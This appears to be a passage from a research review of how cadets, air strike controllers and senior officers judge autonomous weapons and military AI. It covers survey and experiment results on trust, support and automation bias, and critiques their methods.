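| Consideration | Kind | Cadets who called it important |
|---|---|---|
| Less harm to civilians, allies and Australian forces (three separate items) | Benefit | 83–89% |
| Accuracy of targeting and identification | Risk | Over 86% |
| Safety | Risk | 83% |
| Loss of human control | Risk | 75.5% |
| Accountability | Risk | 59.4% |
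| Weaker command authority | Risk | 53.8% |
| Weaker unit cohesion | Risk | 45.4% |
| New jobs and skills | Benefit | 33.6% |
| Lower costs | Benefit | 26.5% |
| Less harm to enemy combatants | Benefit | Under 12% |

The cadets cared mostly about what an operator or commander would ask of any weapon, which is whether it hits the right target and whether it endangers its own side. Better engineering and testing could address both concerns. Accountability, which is central for many ethicists, ranked lower, though a clear majority of the cadets still called it important. Galliott and Wyatt suggest that it worried the cadets less because officers have to think about it anyway. Loss of human control is harder to classify, because an ethicist may object to it even when the machine performs perfectly, while a cadet may simply fear a robot that runs amok. Galliott and Wyatt lean towards the latter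 explanation for the cadets' concern.

Few cadets gave weight to sparing enemy soldiers. Galliott and Wyatt call this a warning sign and recommend more ethics training. They also recommend introducing cadets to autonomous systems early, through war games and exercises. Their funders included an Australian research centre for trusted autonomous systems and the Australian Department of Defence. Both have an interest in soldiers accepting the technology, although the results did little to promote it.

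These ratings come from asking people directly what matters to them, so they don't show that the cadets who worried most about accuracy were the ones who refused to deploy.

### Crewed aircraft when the enemy is close

American troops who direct air strikes from the ground depend on machines more immediately than the cadets, who were imagining a robot beside them. A missile that lands slightly off target may kill these troops. Joint terminal attack controllers clear aircraft to release weapons near friendly troops, and joint fires observers give them information about targets. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) describes a study of about 450 of these controllers and observers, which ran from 2014 to early 2015.

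Respondents chose between crewed aircraft and armed drones for imagined missions that varied in the danger to the aircrew, the troops on the ground, the mission and civilians. Macdonald and Schneider recruited them by visiting bases and through veterans' groups, social media and contacts in special operations, according to their account in War on the Rocks. This is a snowball sample, in which respondents lead researchers to others. It reaches people who are hard to find, but it may capture a narrow range of views because friends tend to think alike.

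Almost 90 percent of respondents wanted a crewed aircraft when the enemy was nearby and the risk of friendly fire was high, according to *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018), a critique of the study. The share was 63 percent when the mission was dangerous for both the aircrew and the ground troops, according to another critique, *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018). In interviews, controllers even chose a single crewed A-10, an attack aircraft that ground troops love, over ten flown by remote control.

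Macdonald and Schneider use "confidence" for the belief that a drone can do the job and "trust" for the willingness to use one. In Lee and See's terms, the belief is close to trust and the willingness is an intention. The distinction matters to Macdonald and Schneider's argument because they think a controller can believe that a drone works and still not want it overhead. They suggest that controllers wanted pilots with "skin in the game". This resembles what Roff and Danks call thick trust, which depends on knowing someone's reasons, since a pilot who shares the danger has an obvious reason to take care.

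These drones were not autonomous, however. A crew flew each one remotely, and the controller talked to that crew by radio, much as to a fighter pilot. Anderson and colleagues argue that a controller working with a Reaper, the larger of the two main US armed drones of the period, is therefore teaming with other people and not with a machine. They have a point, because the study shows how controllers felt about a distant human, which is only indirect evidence of how they would feel about software. If the pilot's absence was what bothered them, software would presumably bother them at least as much, but nobody asked them whether it would.

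### What the drone crews' records show

Anderson and his eight co-authors, who include experienced drone pilots, found that the survey did not match what they had seen in combat. Controllers in the campaign against Islamic State kept calling for drones in situations where almost everyone surveyed preferred a crewed aircraft. In Sirte, Libya, more than 70 percent of Reaper strikes were "danger-close", meaning that friendly troops were near enough to run a significant risk of injury. Some strikes landed within 25 metres of them. The critics say controllers called for the Reaper because it can watch a street for hours and fire a small missile, whereas the smallest guided bombs that fighters usually carry would endanger friendly troops at that distance even with a perfect hit.

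This is strong evidence that controllers were willing to use drones when their lives depended on it, and it seriously undermines any claim that troops refused to trust drones. It is weaker evidence about which aircraft controllers preferred, because a controller who would rather have an A-10 will still take a Reaper if nothing else can hit the target safely. The 70 percent is a share of Reaper strikes, but testing the survey result would require the share of danger-close strikes that controllers gave to Reapers when a suitable crewed aircraft was also available.

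Other figures in the reply can be explained in more than one way. Predators and Reapers flew a third of the Air Force's sorties in the US command area covering the Middle East, but carried out only about 7 percent of its strikes in 2015 and 9 percent in 2016. Someone who believed the survey could take this as proof that controllers preferred fighters to do the shooting. Anderson and colleagues point out that the drones often found the target and handed it to another aircraft, and that they had a part in just over 81 percent of strikes.

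Askonas and Howard, a former controller, count one documented friendly-fire strike on US troops by a drone in Iraq and Afghanistan, against dozens by crewed aircraft. They admit that the comparison is inexact because crewed aircraft were more numerous, and a rate can't be calculated without the number of close-support missions each type flew. Still, the counts don't support the fear that drones were especially dangerous to their own side. They also note that insurgents in those wars had not shot down any fixed-wing aircraft on close support, so respondents had probably never experienced the mission in which the aircrew faced high risk.

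The critics' complaints about the sample are sound. Observers are not certified to control air strikes, so their answers should have been kept separate from the controllers'. Macdonald and Schneider picked ground personnel partly because their jobs did not depend on either kind of aircraft, but about half of the Marine Corps' controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft. Professional self-interest may therefore explain more of the preference than it first appears. The critics have interests too, since several of them flew the drones whose reputation was at stake.

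Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), raised a different objection. He accepted that the preference was real but traced much of it to the "soda straw" view, in which a remote pilot sees sharp video of a small area but misses what surrounds it, while a pilot in a cockpit takes in the whole scene faster. Better drones could fix that, whereas Macdonald and Schneider had written that they would not solve the problem. The A-10 question doesn't settle the disagreement, because a remotely piloted A-10 would lack a pilot on the spot and might also suffer from the narrow view. Researchers could settle it by varying the pilot's location and the field of view separately, for instance by offering controllers a remote crew with a full view of the battlefield.

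The two sides disagree less than their articles suggest. Anderson and colleagues accept that the controllers in the sample preferred crewed aircraft at the time. Macdonald and Schneider call their results a snapshot and say that such preferences can change. Their survey is good evidence that many controllers wanted a pilot overhead in 2014 and 2015, but poor evidence of how many did or what controllers want today. The strike records show that controllers used drones at very close range, whatever they preferred.

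### Whether younger soldiers trust AI more

Armed forces often expect this reluctance to fade as people who grew up with computers join. Lushenko and Sparrow (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War*, tested the assumption that cadets will trust AI in war, and trust it more than their seniors do. Sparrow is a philosopher, so this is one of the few surveys of soldiers that an ethicist helped write.

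The study builds on a distinction between "centaur" teams, in which a human directs machines, and "minotaur" teams, in which an AI system directs humans in the field. A soldier in a minotaur team would depend on the machine for orders as well as protection, which goes further than anything the Australian cadets considered.

In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko discusses the results with Sparrow and Henschke. He says that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. He adds that cadets may be as much "digital immigrants" as natives, so growing up with computers does not guarantee trust in military AI. Senior officers, he says, have instead learned to support capabilities they do not trust. He gives no figures for any of these claims.

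If cadets can be trained to trust an AI commander, their trust reflects their instruction as well as their age, and it isn't evidence that the system deserves it. Sparrow likewise warns against simply deferring to digital natives. People who have lived with a technology for decades may have found out that the early fears were silly, or the fears may have been right and people stopped noticing what they had lost. A survey of young soldiers would look the same either way. Sparrow also doubts that local people would accept a soldier at a checkpoint who explained that a computer had sent him there.

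### Finland, Israel and Ukraine

Evidence from elsewhere suggests that need and danger influence soldiers' attitudes at least as much as familiarity does. In *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the Finnish National Defence University, Turunen and Keinonen (2026) conclude that military necessity remains the main consideration in officers' attitudes to the military use of AI. An officer who thinks this way may accept a system in a desperate war that he or she would reject in a less desperate one.

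The abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes an Israeli experiment in which researchers gave 2,015 military personnel a replica of a real AI targeting system. Participants tended to resist the system's advice, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. They may have wanted to protect civilians or avoid blame. The American controllers were thinking mainly of their own comrades, but both groups became warier of the machine when an error could do more harm.

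Ukraine should be the best place to study willingness, because soldiers there fight with drones every day. The drones have changed since the American dispute. The Hoover Institution, introducing a 2025 book by Schneider and Macdonald, describes a war of cheap quadcopters, mines and missiles in which the Predator and Reaper look out of date. Russian jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone and lowers hit rates. *Emerging Technologies And The Enduring Principles Of War In European Officer Education* cites Reuters reporting that this has driven the search for autonomy and for drones guided through fibre-optic cable.

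Accounts of that search describe the equipment in far more detail than the opinions of the people who use it, and those opinions are hard to infer from use alone. A crew whose drone loses its signal short of the target may switch to automatic guidance because the drone would otherwise be wasted. The choice between cable and autonomy could reveal more, because both defeat jamming but the cable keeps a person in control to the end. If a crew had both available, with similar range and cost, and still chose the autonomous drone, it would be showing real willingness to delegate. Interviews would have to establish why, since a crew might also choose it to spare the pilot's attention or leave the launch site sooner.

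### Age, experience and danger

Age explains little in these studies, partly because none of them isolates it. The Australian cadets were nearly all under 25 and still disagreed about a robot that could use force without direct oversight. But Galliott and Wyatt did not ask older officers the same questions, and those officers might have been even more reluctant. When researchers compare cadets with colonels, the two groups also differ in rank, combat experience and responsibility for others. A fairer test would follow one generation as it rose through the ranks, or question soldiers and civilians of the same age.

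Experience seems to make controllers slightly more favorable to drones, though the evidence is thin. Macdonald and Schneider found that neither service in Iraq or Afghanistan nor having directed an armed drone in combat was significantly linked to a controller's preference. Respondents had used drones for an average of 20 percent of the strikes they controlled. Those above that average were slightly more favorable to drones, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.308). The share preferring drones doubled among controllers who had talked to drone pilots more than average, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.115).

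A statistically insignificant result does not rule out an effect, particularly when few respondents had much experience. Causation could also run the other way, because controllers who like drones may ask for them more often and get to know their crews. A study that follows the same force for several years, as the Auto-GCAS study did, is better suited to the question.

Danger has the clearest influence on willingness. The American controllers wanted a pilot most when friendly troops were close to the enemy, and the Israeli personnel resisted advice most when civilians were at risk. The Australian cadets considered a combat mission in general terms, so some may have pictured a street battle and others a robot carrying supplies. Fourteen percent of Army cadets flatly refused to deploy with the third robot, compared with 7.8 percent of Navy cadets. Different ideas of the mission could explain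 part of this gap, since a future infantry officer would expect to stand much closer to the robot.

### What a classroom answer can predict

A cadet who ticks "unwilling" will rarely be able to refuse, because soldiers deploy with the equipment and units they are given. The answer therefore poorly predicts who will deploy. Galliott and Wyatt expect unwillingness to show later and less openly. If a lieutenant distrusts a robot, the platoon will probably distrust it too, and may ignore it, use it as little as possible or leave it behind. Their prediction is plausible, and it resembles what happened in the squadrons that flew with Auto-GCAS switched off.

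Such attitudes can also change quickly. A survey of F-16 pilots while Auto-GCAS was still in development would have been right about the early trouble but wrong about the eventual outcome. The software's successes were dramatic, visible and easy to credit. Armed robots may lack that advantage, because a robot that correctly holds its fire produces no striking video for people to share.

Cadets also differ from the people they stand in for. In the experiment by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, West Point cadets handled advice from an algorithm better than the public did, but Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Galliott and Wyatt themselves want a follow-up with sergeants and long-serving soldiers, whose advice a new lieutenant is likely to take.

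Comparisons within a survey should be more reliable than its totals. A different word for "robot" or a recent accident could easily change the 51.7 percent who accepted the third robot, but it would probably shift the answers about the second robot too, leaving much of the gap between them. Planners could therefore reasonably expect young officers to balk when a machine may use force without direct oversight, without relying on the exact number who will. The cadets of 2019 have since had time to become commanders. Asking them the same four questions again, and comparing their answers with what their units do with the robots they receive, would test the prediction directly.

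## Approval without trust: what commanders and staff officers say

Commanders decide whether other people will use a robot, while cadets asked about robots imagine standing beside one. A commander may support a system despite distrusting it because the alternatives look worse. In October 2023, Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, ran two experiments that help show whether officers do this.

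### Who supervises the machine

Lushenko (2023) describes the first experiment in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges each read one of five scenarios. Four described an AI technology used for either battlefield tactics or overall strategy, and supervised by either a person or a machine. The fifth, a baseline, left out both details. The officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

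| Name | What the AI works on | Who supervises | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Tactics | A person | Less support than minotaur warfare received |
| Minotaur | Tactics | A machine | Support about 6.5 percent above baseline, and higher than trust |
| Mosaic | Strategy | A person | Trust 10.5 percent below baseline |
| Singleton | Strategy | A machine | Trust 18.8 percent and support 18.3 percent below baseline |

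The Reaper drone is an example of centaur warfare, because it can fly on autopilot but people choose its targets. In mosaic warfare, people choose the strategy, while algorithms predict the enemy's moves and help organise supplies.

If the baseline average on the scale had been 3, a fall of 18.8 percent would take it to about 2.4, and a rise of 6.5 percent to about 3.2.

Machine supervision explains only part of the officers' unease about strategy. Trust was 10.5 percent lower even when a person supervised, and machine supervision lowered it by roughly another 8 points. The 10.5 percent figure is less certain because it passed only one of the article's two statistical tests. Lushenko's conclusion that officers consistently prefer human control holds for strategy, but for tactics they supported machine supervision more than human supervision. He thinks they expect AI to shorten the time between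 finding a target and hitting it, which senior leaders consider the key to beating a comparable enemy.

Support for minotaur warfare rises by only 0.2 on a five-point scale. If this survey drew about as many officers as the second, which had nearly 100, each of its five groups contained only about 20 people, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance. The gap between support and trust is better established. Lushenko reports that it is statistically significant, and because each officer gave both ratings, it can't be due to one group happening to contain more enthusiasts than another.

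A gap between average support and average trust doesn't prove that any officer approved of a system he or she distrusted. Suppose average support was 3.2 and average trust was 2.9. Those averages could arise because some officers backed a machine they expected to fail, or because many were neutral about its reliability and mildly in favour of having it. Counting the officers who rated support 4 or 5 and trust 1 or 2 would show whether any held both views. One officer in the second experiment came close, writing "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is" and then accepting that AI is a big part of the future.

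Officers' ratings also varied with their other beliefs and their education. Those who thought the United States had a moral obligation to use such technology abroad trusted and supported it more. Those who feared losing an AI arms race trusted it more, and those with more education trusted it less. These are correlations, since beliefs and education can't be assigned at random. The arms race correlation is odd if trust means expecting a system to work, because China buying a drone doesn't make an American one more reliable. Officers who want a technology may persuade themselves that it works, or they may use the trust scale to express approval.

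### Nine features of an imagined weapon

The second experiment, the conjoint study, can show what raises or lowers trust ratings. It didn't measure support, so it can't confirm the gap between trust and support.

The 2026 article omits the sample size from its main text, but Lushenko gave it in a 2024 account of the same survey for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Nearly 100 officers gave usable responses, producing more than 800 ratings. The analysis allows for the fact that nine ratings from one officer are not independent. In the earlier account, Lushenko also describes the officers as a convenience sample that does not represent the Army or the Navy. The study was careful within those limits. Lushenko registered his plan in advance and showed officers the same scenario at the beginning and the end, and their two answers agreed 87 percent of the time.

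The study converted its five-point answers to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25. Each effect below is the average change in the rating when one feature changes.

| Change in the scenario | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths: from the fewest (0–2) to the most | −0.31 |
| Precision: from moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Regulation: from none to international | +0.10 |
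| Autonomy: from control shared with a person to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| Purpose: from strikes to gathering intelligence | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission: from medium to high | +0.04 |
| Platform (ground, air or space) | No clear effect |
| Which other country uses the technology | No clear effect |

(Some of these figures shift by 0.01 depending on what else the analysis controls for. The ninth feature was the number of friendly soldiers saved, and trust was low when the system saved very few.)

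The highest number of civilian deaths therefore lowered a system's average rating by a little more than one step on the five-point scale, and full autonomy lowered it by about a third of a step. Lushenko sometimes describes these effects as changes in the probability of trust, but he calculated them from ratings, so an average of 0.59 does not mean that 59 percent of officers trusted the system.

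The size of an effect also depends on how widely the researcher varies the feature, so the results don't show that officers care three times as much about civilian deaths as about autonomy. One officer mentioned a system that could cause 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties to save two soldiers at most, whereas even the least precise system was moderately precise. If some scenarios had included a very inaccurate weapon, precision might have had a much larger effect.

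Maximum precision raised officers' trust slightly more than full autonomy lowered it, so on average officers would trust a very precise autonomous system about as much as a moderately precise one that shared control with a person. One officer proposed this kind of trade-off, asking for precision above 95 percent in strike systems "without a human to hold accountable".

Some officers may refuse any such exchange, but an average doesn't show whether everyone is mildly reluctant or a few refuse absolutely. If one officer in five marked autonomous systems down by two full steps and the rest ignored autonomy, average trust would fall by 0.10, almost exactly what the experiment found. Officers were also less willing to make the exchange when killing was involved. Full autonomy combined with strikes lowered trust by 0.12, while shared control combined with harmless jobs such as relaying communications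 raised it.

The officers did not read about a "war room", although Lushenko presents their answers as evidence about strategic decisions made there. The scenarios described features such as precision, platform and strikes, which suit a weapon or a surveillance system better than a strategic adviser. His article for the Modern War Institute describes the same answers as trust in machines on the battlefield, which fits the questions better. He argues that officers' attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, but in his first experiment they judged machine supervision very differently for tactics and for strategy. He invites doubters to repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios.

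### How far officers distrust full autonomy

According to Lushenko, officers want some help from AI but do not endorse handing decisions over to it completely. One officer commented that AI should not make the final decision to go ahead, and another distrusted any autonomous system without human oversight.

The officers' ratings were less negative than their comments. Their trust in fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, or about 3.4 out of 5 on the original scale, with a margin of error from 0.56 to 0.62. That is lower than the 0.68 average for shared control, but it is above the midpoint of 0.5, so they leaned slightly towards trusting full autonomy. The only average Lushenko reports below the midpoint is 0.47, for systems that killed the most civilians.

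The 0.59 covers systems that gathered intelligence or relayed messages as well as those that carried out strikes, and the figure for strikes alone would be lower. It therefore doesn't show that officers would trust an autonomous weapon to choose its targets, though it does show that "officers distrust autonomous systems" is too strong a summary. Officers trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so it would also be wrong to say that they want as much human control as possible. An officer may reasonably think that a person working the machine by hand adds errors or loses the benefit of having it.

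The experiments also differ on how much officers trust military AI in general. Lushenko calls the officers in the first one generally distrusting, while almost all the averages in the second are above the midpoint. The scenarios probably explain much of this difference. Officers in both experiments learned what the AI worked on and who supervised it, but those in the second also learned how precise it was, how many soldiers it saved and how much it helped the mission. This gave them far more reason to trust it when those results were good.

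### Why regulation raises trust

Systems under international regulation averaged 0.67 and those under US regulation 0.66, a difference that was not statistically significant. These averages suggest that officers wanted regulation but had little preference between international and US rules. Lushenko nonetheless emphasises international oversight, which some officers specifically requested.

It is less obvious why regulation should affect trust. Lushenko defines trust only in terms of expected performance, and each scenario already stated how precise the system was, how many civilians it killed and how much it contributed. Regulation varied independently of these, so an officer had little reason to expect a regulated system to work better than an unregulated one with the same record.

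The definition could still hold, because officers who respond to regulation may still be predicting performance. They may take regulation as a sign that somebody has tested the system in ways the scenario left out, such as for resistance to hacking or behaviour in unfamiliar terrain.

The article's own explanations, though, concern blame and lawfulness. Lushenko suggests that broad international rules may help to spread responsibility when civilians die, and that approval from Congress may shield commanders from blame. His evidence about Congress is weak. Officers who favoured congressional approval trusted AI more, but this was a belief they already held, not a feature he varied, and the result is only marginally significant. One officer wanted international oversight to make sure that the technology complied with international law. Blame matters to the commander's career and lawfulness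 to whether the use is right, but a machine can still miss its target when its use is lawful and the commander is protected from blame.

The comments about casualties are similar. One officer would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. This is a view about which deaths are tolerable, and it would make sense even if everyone knew exactly what the system would do. Lushenko treats such comments as moral judgements and uses them against scholars like Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who argue that remote and autonomous weapons erode moral restraint. These scholars could reply that the erosion happens to people who use such weapons for years, whereas the survey shows only that officers care about civilian deaths when a scenario gives them the number.

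The trust ratings probably reflect both how officers expected the machine to perform and whether they thought approving it would be safe for them and right in itself. If so, the first experiment may understate the gap between support and trust, because the trust scores already include some approval. Officers who appeared to be rating reliability may also have been partly answering the ethicist's question of whether the system should be used. A future survey could separate these judgements by asking, for each scenario, whether the system will work as described, whether the officer would authorise it and whether using it would be right. If regulation changed only the last two answers, its effect would not come from expected performance.

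### Finnish staff officers in 2023 and 2025

Turunen and Keinonen asked students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course broader questions in 2023 and 2025. The 134 respondents, 69 percent of those invited, came from every branch of the Finnish Defence Forces and from the Border Guard. They were told to assume that there was no legal obstacle and other NATO members had approved a similar solution, so anyone who still objected must have had another reason, such as doubts about the technology or a belief that a person should answer for killing. These assumptions also make it easier to agree, so the answers may overstate support for systems whose legality is disputed.

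One statement, close to the idea of minotaur warfare in the American survey, was that advanced AI could independently manage precisely defined and limited operations, including giving orders to soldiers. Many respondents replied that a machine must not make decisions that affect lives or the use of lethal force. Others could accept a machine's order where there was practically no alternative to the action, and some suggested that AI could command autonomous systems but not people. The American officers seem more relaxed, though their scenarios may not have stated that soldiers would take orders from software.

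Another statement was about whether officers could depend directly on an AI-generated common operational picture, the shared display of where forces are and what they are doing. Many said they could, provided the system had proved reliable in tests and in practice and they could understand how it worked. Some thought AI would make fewer mistakes than a single person. Others did not trust it yet but expected to later. One would expect these answers from people trying to calibrate their trust, since their conditions concern the machine and its record.

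The officers' views on limits changed most clearly over time. Turunen and Keinonen asked whether the armed forces should confine AI to routine data collection and monitoring. In autumn 2025, most responses favored using it as fully and widely as possible. The researchers call this change significant, apparently meaning large rather than statistically significant, since their analysis counted answers and grouped comments into themes. The surveys presumably reached different classes of students, so individuals may not have changed their minds.

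The officers' reasons suggest that support rose, but are weaker evidence about trust. The officers argued that limits would only give the adversary an advantage, and that some countries would develop military AI whatever the West did. Someone could accept both arguments without thinking AI had become more reliable. But AI improved a great deal between the two surveys, and some officers may have trusted it more as a result. Turunen and Keinonen go further than their respondents when they conclude that moral superiority is too risky for a small nation, because many of the same officers insisted on human responsibility for lethal force.

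### Evidence from Britain

Lushenko suggests that his findings may hold in other countries, citing research on senior British officers by Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*. The study deals with human augmentation, the use of science or technology to push a person's body or mind beyond its normal limits, although Lushenko describes it as a study of attitudes to AI. Miron and colleagues held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving military personnel about nine ethical principles, including necessity, informed consent, privacy and international law. Some of these principles would also matter for autonomous weapons. But consent means something different when the armed forces want to alter a soldier's body than when they want to send a drone, so the study cannot confirm what British officers think of AI.

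The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) examines AI in British battlefield command through published work and interviews with defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI. It finds that AI could give commanders greater agility and a better view of events, but also raises problems of technological limits, legal accountability and the involvement of private companies. A commander could be satisfied that a program works and still worry about depending on the company that updates it. The study also predicts that AI will change command posts and how the military sees itself, so some resistance may come from officers defending their idea of what command is. Because the interviewees included lawyers and managers of AI projects, the findings do not reflect commanders' opinions alone, and the interviews do not show how many officers share them.

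Britain's most senior officer, Knighton, has been much less hesitant in public. City AM's *UK defence chief* reports a 2026 speech in which he said that the side that adopts technology faster will win. He wants AI to help with intelligence, electronic warfare, planning and drone swarms. He also complained that military headquarters are bloated, and said he wants them to change from "people enabled by technology" to "technology enabled by people". The speech is good evidence of official support for military AI, but poor evidence of how far Knighton trusts any particular system.

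### Officers in a classroom

Staff college students are only a substitute for commanders in combat, but they are a better one than the public or most cadets, because the American students were mostly between 36 and 55, and many had deployed and made decisions about drones. According to the Modern War Institute article, nearly 500 cadets who took the same conjoint survey trusted the technology more than these officers did. Seniority, or something associated with it, therefore seems to matter.

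But a student rating a scenario has no troops waiting for an answer and no superior demanding results. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep that affect decisions in a crisis. The survey was also quick. He treated a completion time of one to ten minutes as a sign that an officer was paying attention, which leaves at most about a minute for each combination of nine features. A real commander might take weeks to approve a new system, using test reports and legal advice, and then have seconds to decide whether to let it continue.

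It isn't clear whether combat would make commanders more or less willing to accept a machine. Exhausted commanders under attack may accept one they would have questioned in a classroom, but those who could lose their careers over one strike may be more cautious. The surveys show which factors experienced officers think they should consider, and how they would weigh them when calm.

### Why commanders approve systems they distrust

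Officers most readily cite rivals as their reason for approving these systems. The Finnish officers named Russia, and the Americans who feared an arms race rated AI more highly. Yet in the conjoint experiment, trust was about the same whether the other country using the technology was China, Russia or an American ally. These findings are consistent if rivalry gives officers a reason to adopt a machine without making them trust it more. One officer thought that Chinese use made a system less trustworthy, because China might have learned how to counter it. The experiment is a weak test of rivalry, though, because every scenario was set in a war against a peer adversary and the Army had already adopted the technology. Competitive pressure was therefore present throughout, and changing which other country used the technology could add little to it.

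A machine that commanders distrust can still be the best option when people are too slow. If missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each interception, as Scuds did in 1991, a commander only has to believe that the machine will do better than people would. Balis and O'Neill argue more generally that insisting on meaningful human control is no longer enough to win confidence in military AI, because the technology is becoming too widespread and advancing too fast.

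Haste also makes trust harder to earn. According to Computer Weekly, Knighton said that the frontier of AI changes every six months and that Britain would gain a clear advantage by keeping up. F-16 pilots took about three years to reach very high trust in Auto-GCAS, a program with one narrow job. A model that changed every six months would go through six versions in that time, and some of what operators learned about one version's strengths and faults might not apply to the next. A commander who wants the newest model will therefore often have to approve it before anyone has good reason to trust it.

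Officers who report strong support may also be repeating what their service has decided. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to embrace forms of warfare they would not choose themselves, especially minotaur warfare, which he says is the basis of emerging Army and Navy concepts. The conjoint survey removed identifying details, which should have made candour easier, but people who have spent twenty years in an organisation may support its plans sincerely and out of habit. If this explains the gap between support and trust, support would fall quickly once the leadership changed its mind, whereas support based on rivalry or speed would not.

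Lushenko considers approval without trust a serious problem. It can be, but a commander who approves a system and trusts it completely may be more dangerous. Distrust is useful when it leads to limits, such as the standby rule for Patriot launchers after the Tornado shootdown, but harmful when the commander keeps it private. The crew may then reasonably assume that someone senior believes the system works, when the commander actually approved it because the enemy had one. If the order also stated where the commander expects the system to fail and what the crew should check, the crew could know about these weaknesses from the start instead of having to discover them.

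## Calibration: whether military users accept the right advice

A crew that knows where its system tends to fail still has to decide whether to follow each recommendation. If the crew's trust is calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with the system's reliability, the crew should follow good advice more often than bad. Automation bias is the mistake of relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants. The user may follow wrong advice (an error of commission), as the Patriot crew did when it fired at the British Tornado, or may miss a problem because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence for following it.

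### Why curing one error can worsen the other

Suppose an operator disagrees with a drone's identification 100 times, and the drone is right in 60 of those cases. If the operator defers to the drone in 50 of the 100 cases, chosen at random, they will on average accept 20 wrong identifications and reject 30 right ones. A stern warning about AI might persuade the operator to defer only 30 times. If those cases are also random, the operator will on average accept only 12 wrong identifications but reject 42 right ones. To reduce both errors, the operator has to get better at telling good advice from bad. If 40 of the 50 identifications they accepted were right, they would accept only 10 wrong ones and reject only 20 right ones.

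*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the two problems separate names. Reliance loss is the drop in performance from following advice too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss is the drop from following it on the wrong occasions. The remedies may also differ. Someone who misjudges how accurate the AI is may only need to see its test results. Someone who knows its accuracy but follows it on the wrong occasions may need stronger incentives to think, or a better display.

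To see both errors, researchers have to record what people thought before they got the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure how often people who start wrong accept right advice, and how often people who start right resist wrong advice. They leave out trials in which the person already agreed with the AI, because those can't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. In their experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who saw only the AI's verdict accepted right advice 30 percent of the time and resisted wrong advice 72 percent of the time. Highlighting the words behind the verdict raised the first figure to 39 percent and left the second about the same, at 69 percent.

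Other explanations have worked less well. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to accept right advice but worse at resisting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations had about the same effect on whether people followed the AI when it was right as when it was wrong, so they did little to help people judge the advice.

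Warnings have a similar problem. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 online workers answered questions, saw advice from a language model and answered again. On logic questions from the US law school admission test, their choices depended on how the model presented its advice.

| Form of the advice | Accepted right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with an explanation | 66% | 44% |
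| The same, with a reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% |
| The same, with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 63% |

The last two designs made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice. They also seem to have made people less likely to accept right advice, although those drops could be due to chance. Only the plain reminder improved both figures, and it did not do so in a second task, estimating the number of objects in a picture. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, cites this experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That slightly understates how well the reminder worked on the logic questions, but it fits the second task. On the logic questions, people also gained more confidence after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones, so an operator's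 confidence may be a poor guide to whether the decision was right.

### What a little knowledge of AI does

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to what a junior member of a weapon crew might do in air defence than hotel reviews or logic puzzles are. In 2022 they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. Participants learned which features to look for, such as the shape of the tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, with features partly or completely hidden.

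After most answers, a "team member" offered a recommendation, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. These details and the correctness of the advice varied at random.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI from their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent for those with moderate scores and fell to 16 percent for those with the highest. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this view, a short course on AI could make an operator more prone to automation bias than no course.

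That conclusion needs care because the curve shows how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong to. Someone who corrects a mistake counts the same as someone who abandons a right answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this measure the "switch fraction" and treats appropriate reliance as harder to measure. Horowitz and Kahn also give a more direct test, for participants who had done badly during practice. Among those with the least AI background, about half of the changes were improvements, as one would expect if they were following advice blindly, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most. So a strong background did seem to help people tell good advice from bad, but the evidence that a little knowledge does harm is weaker.

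The top of the curve is also based on few people. Only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index with a maximum of 1. The researchers did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so people with a strong background in it may have differed in other ways, such as being more careful with surveys.

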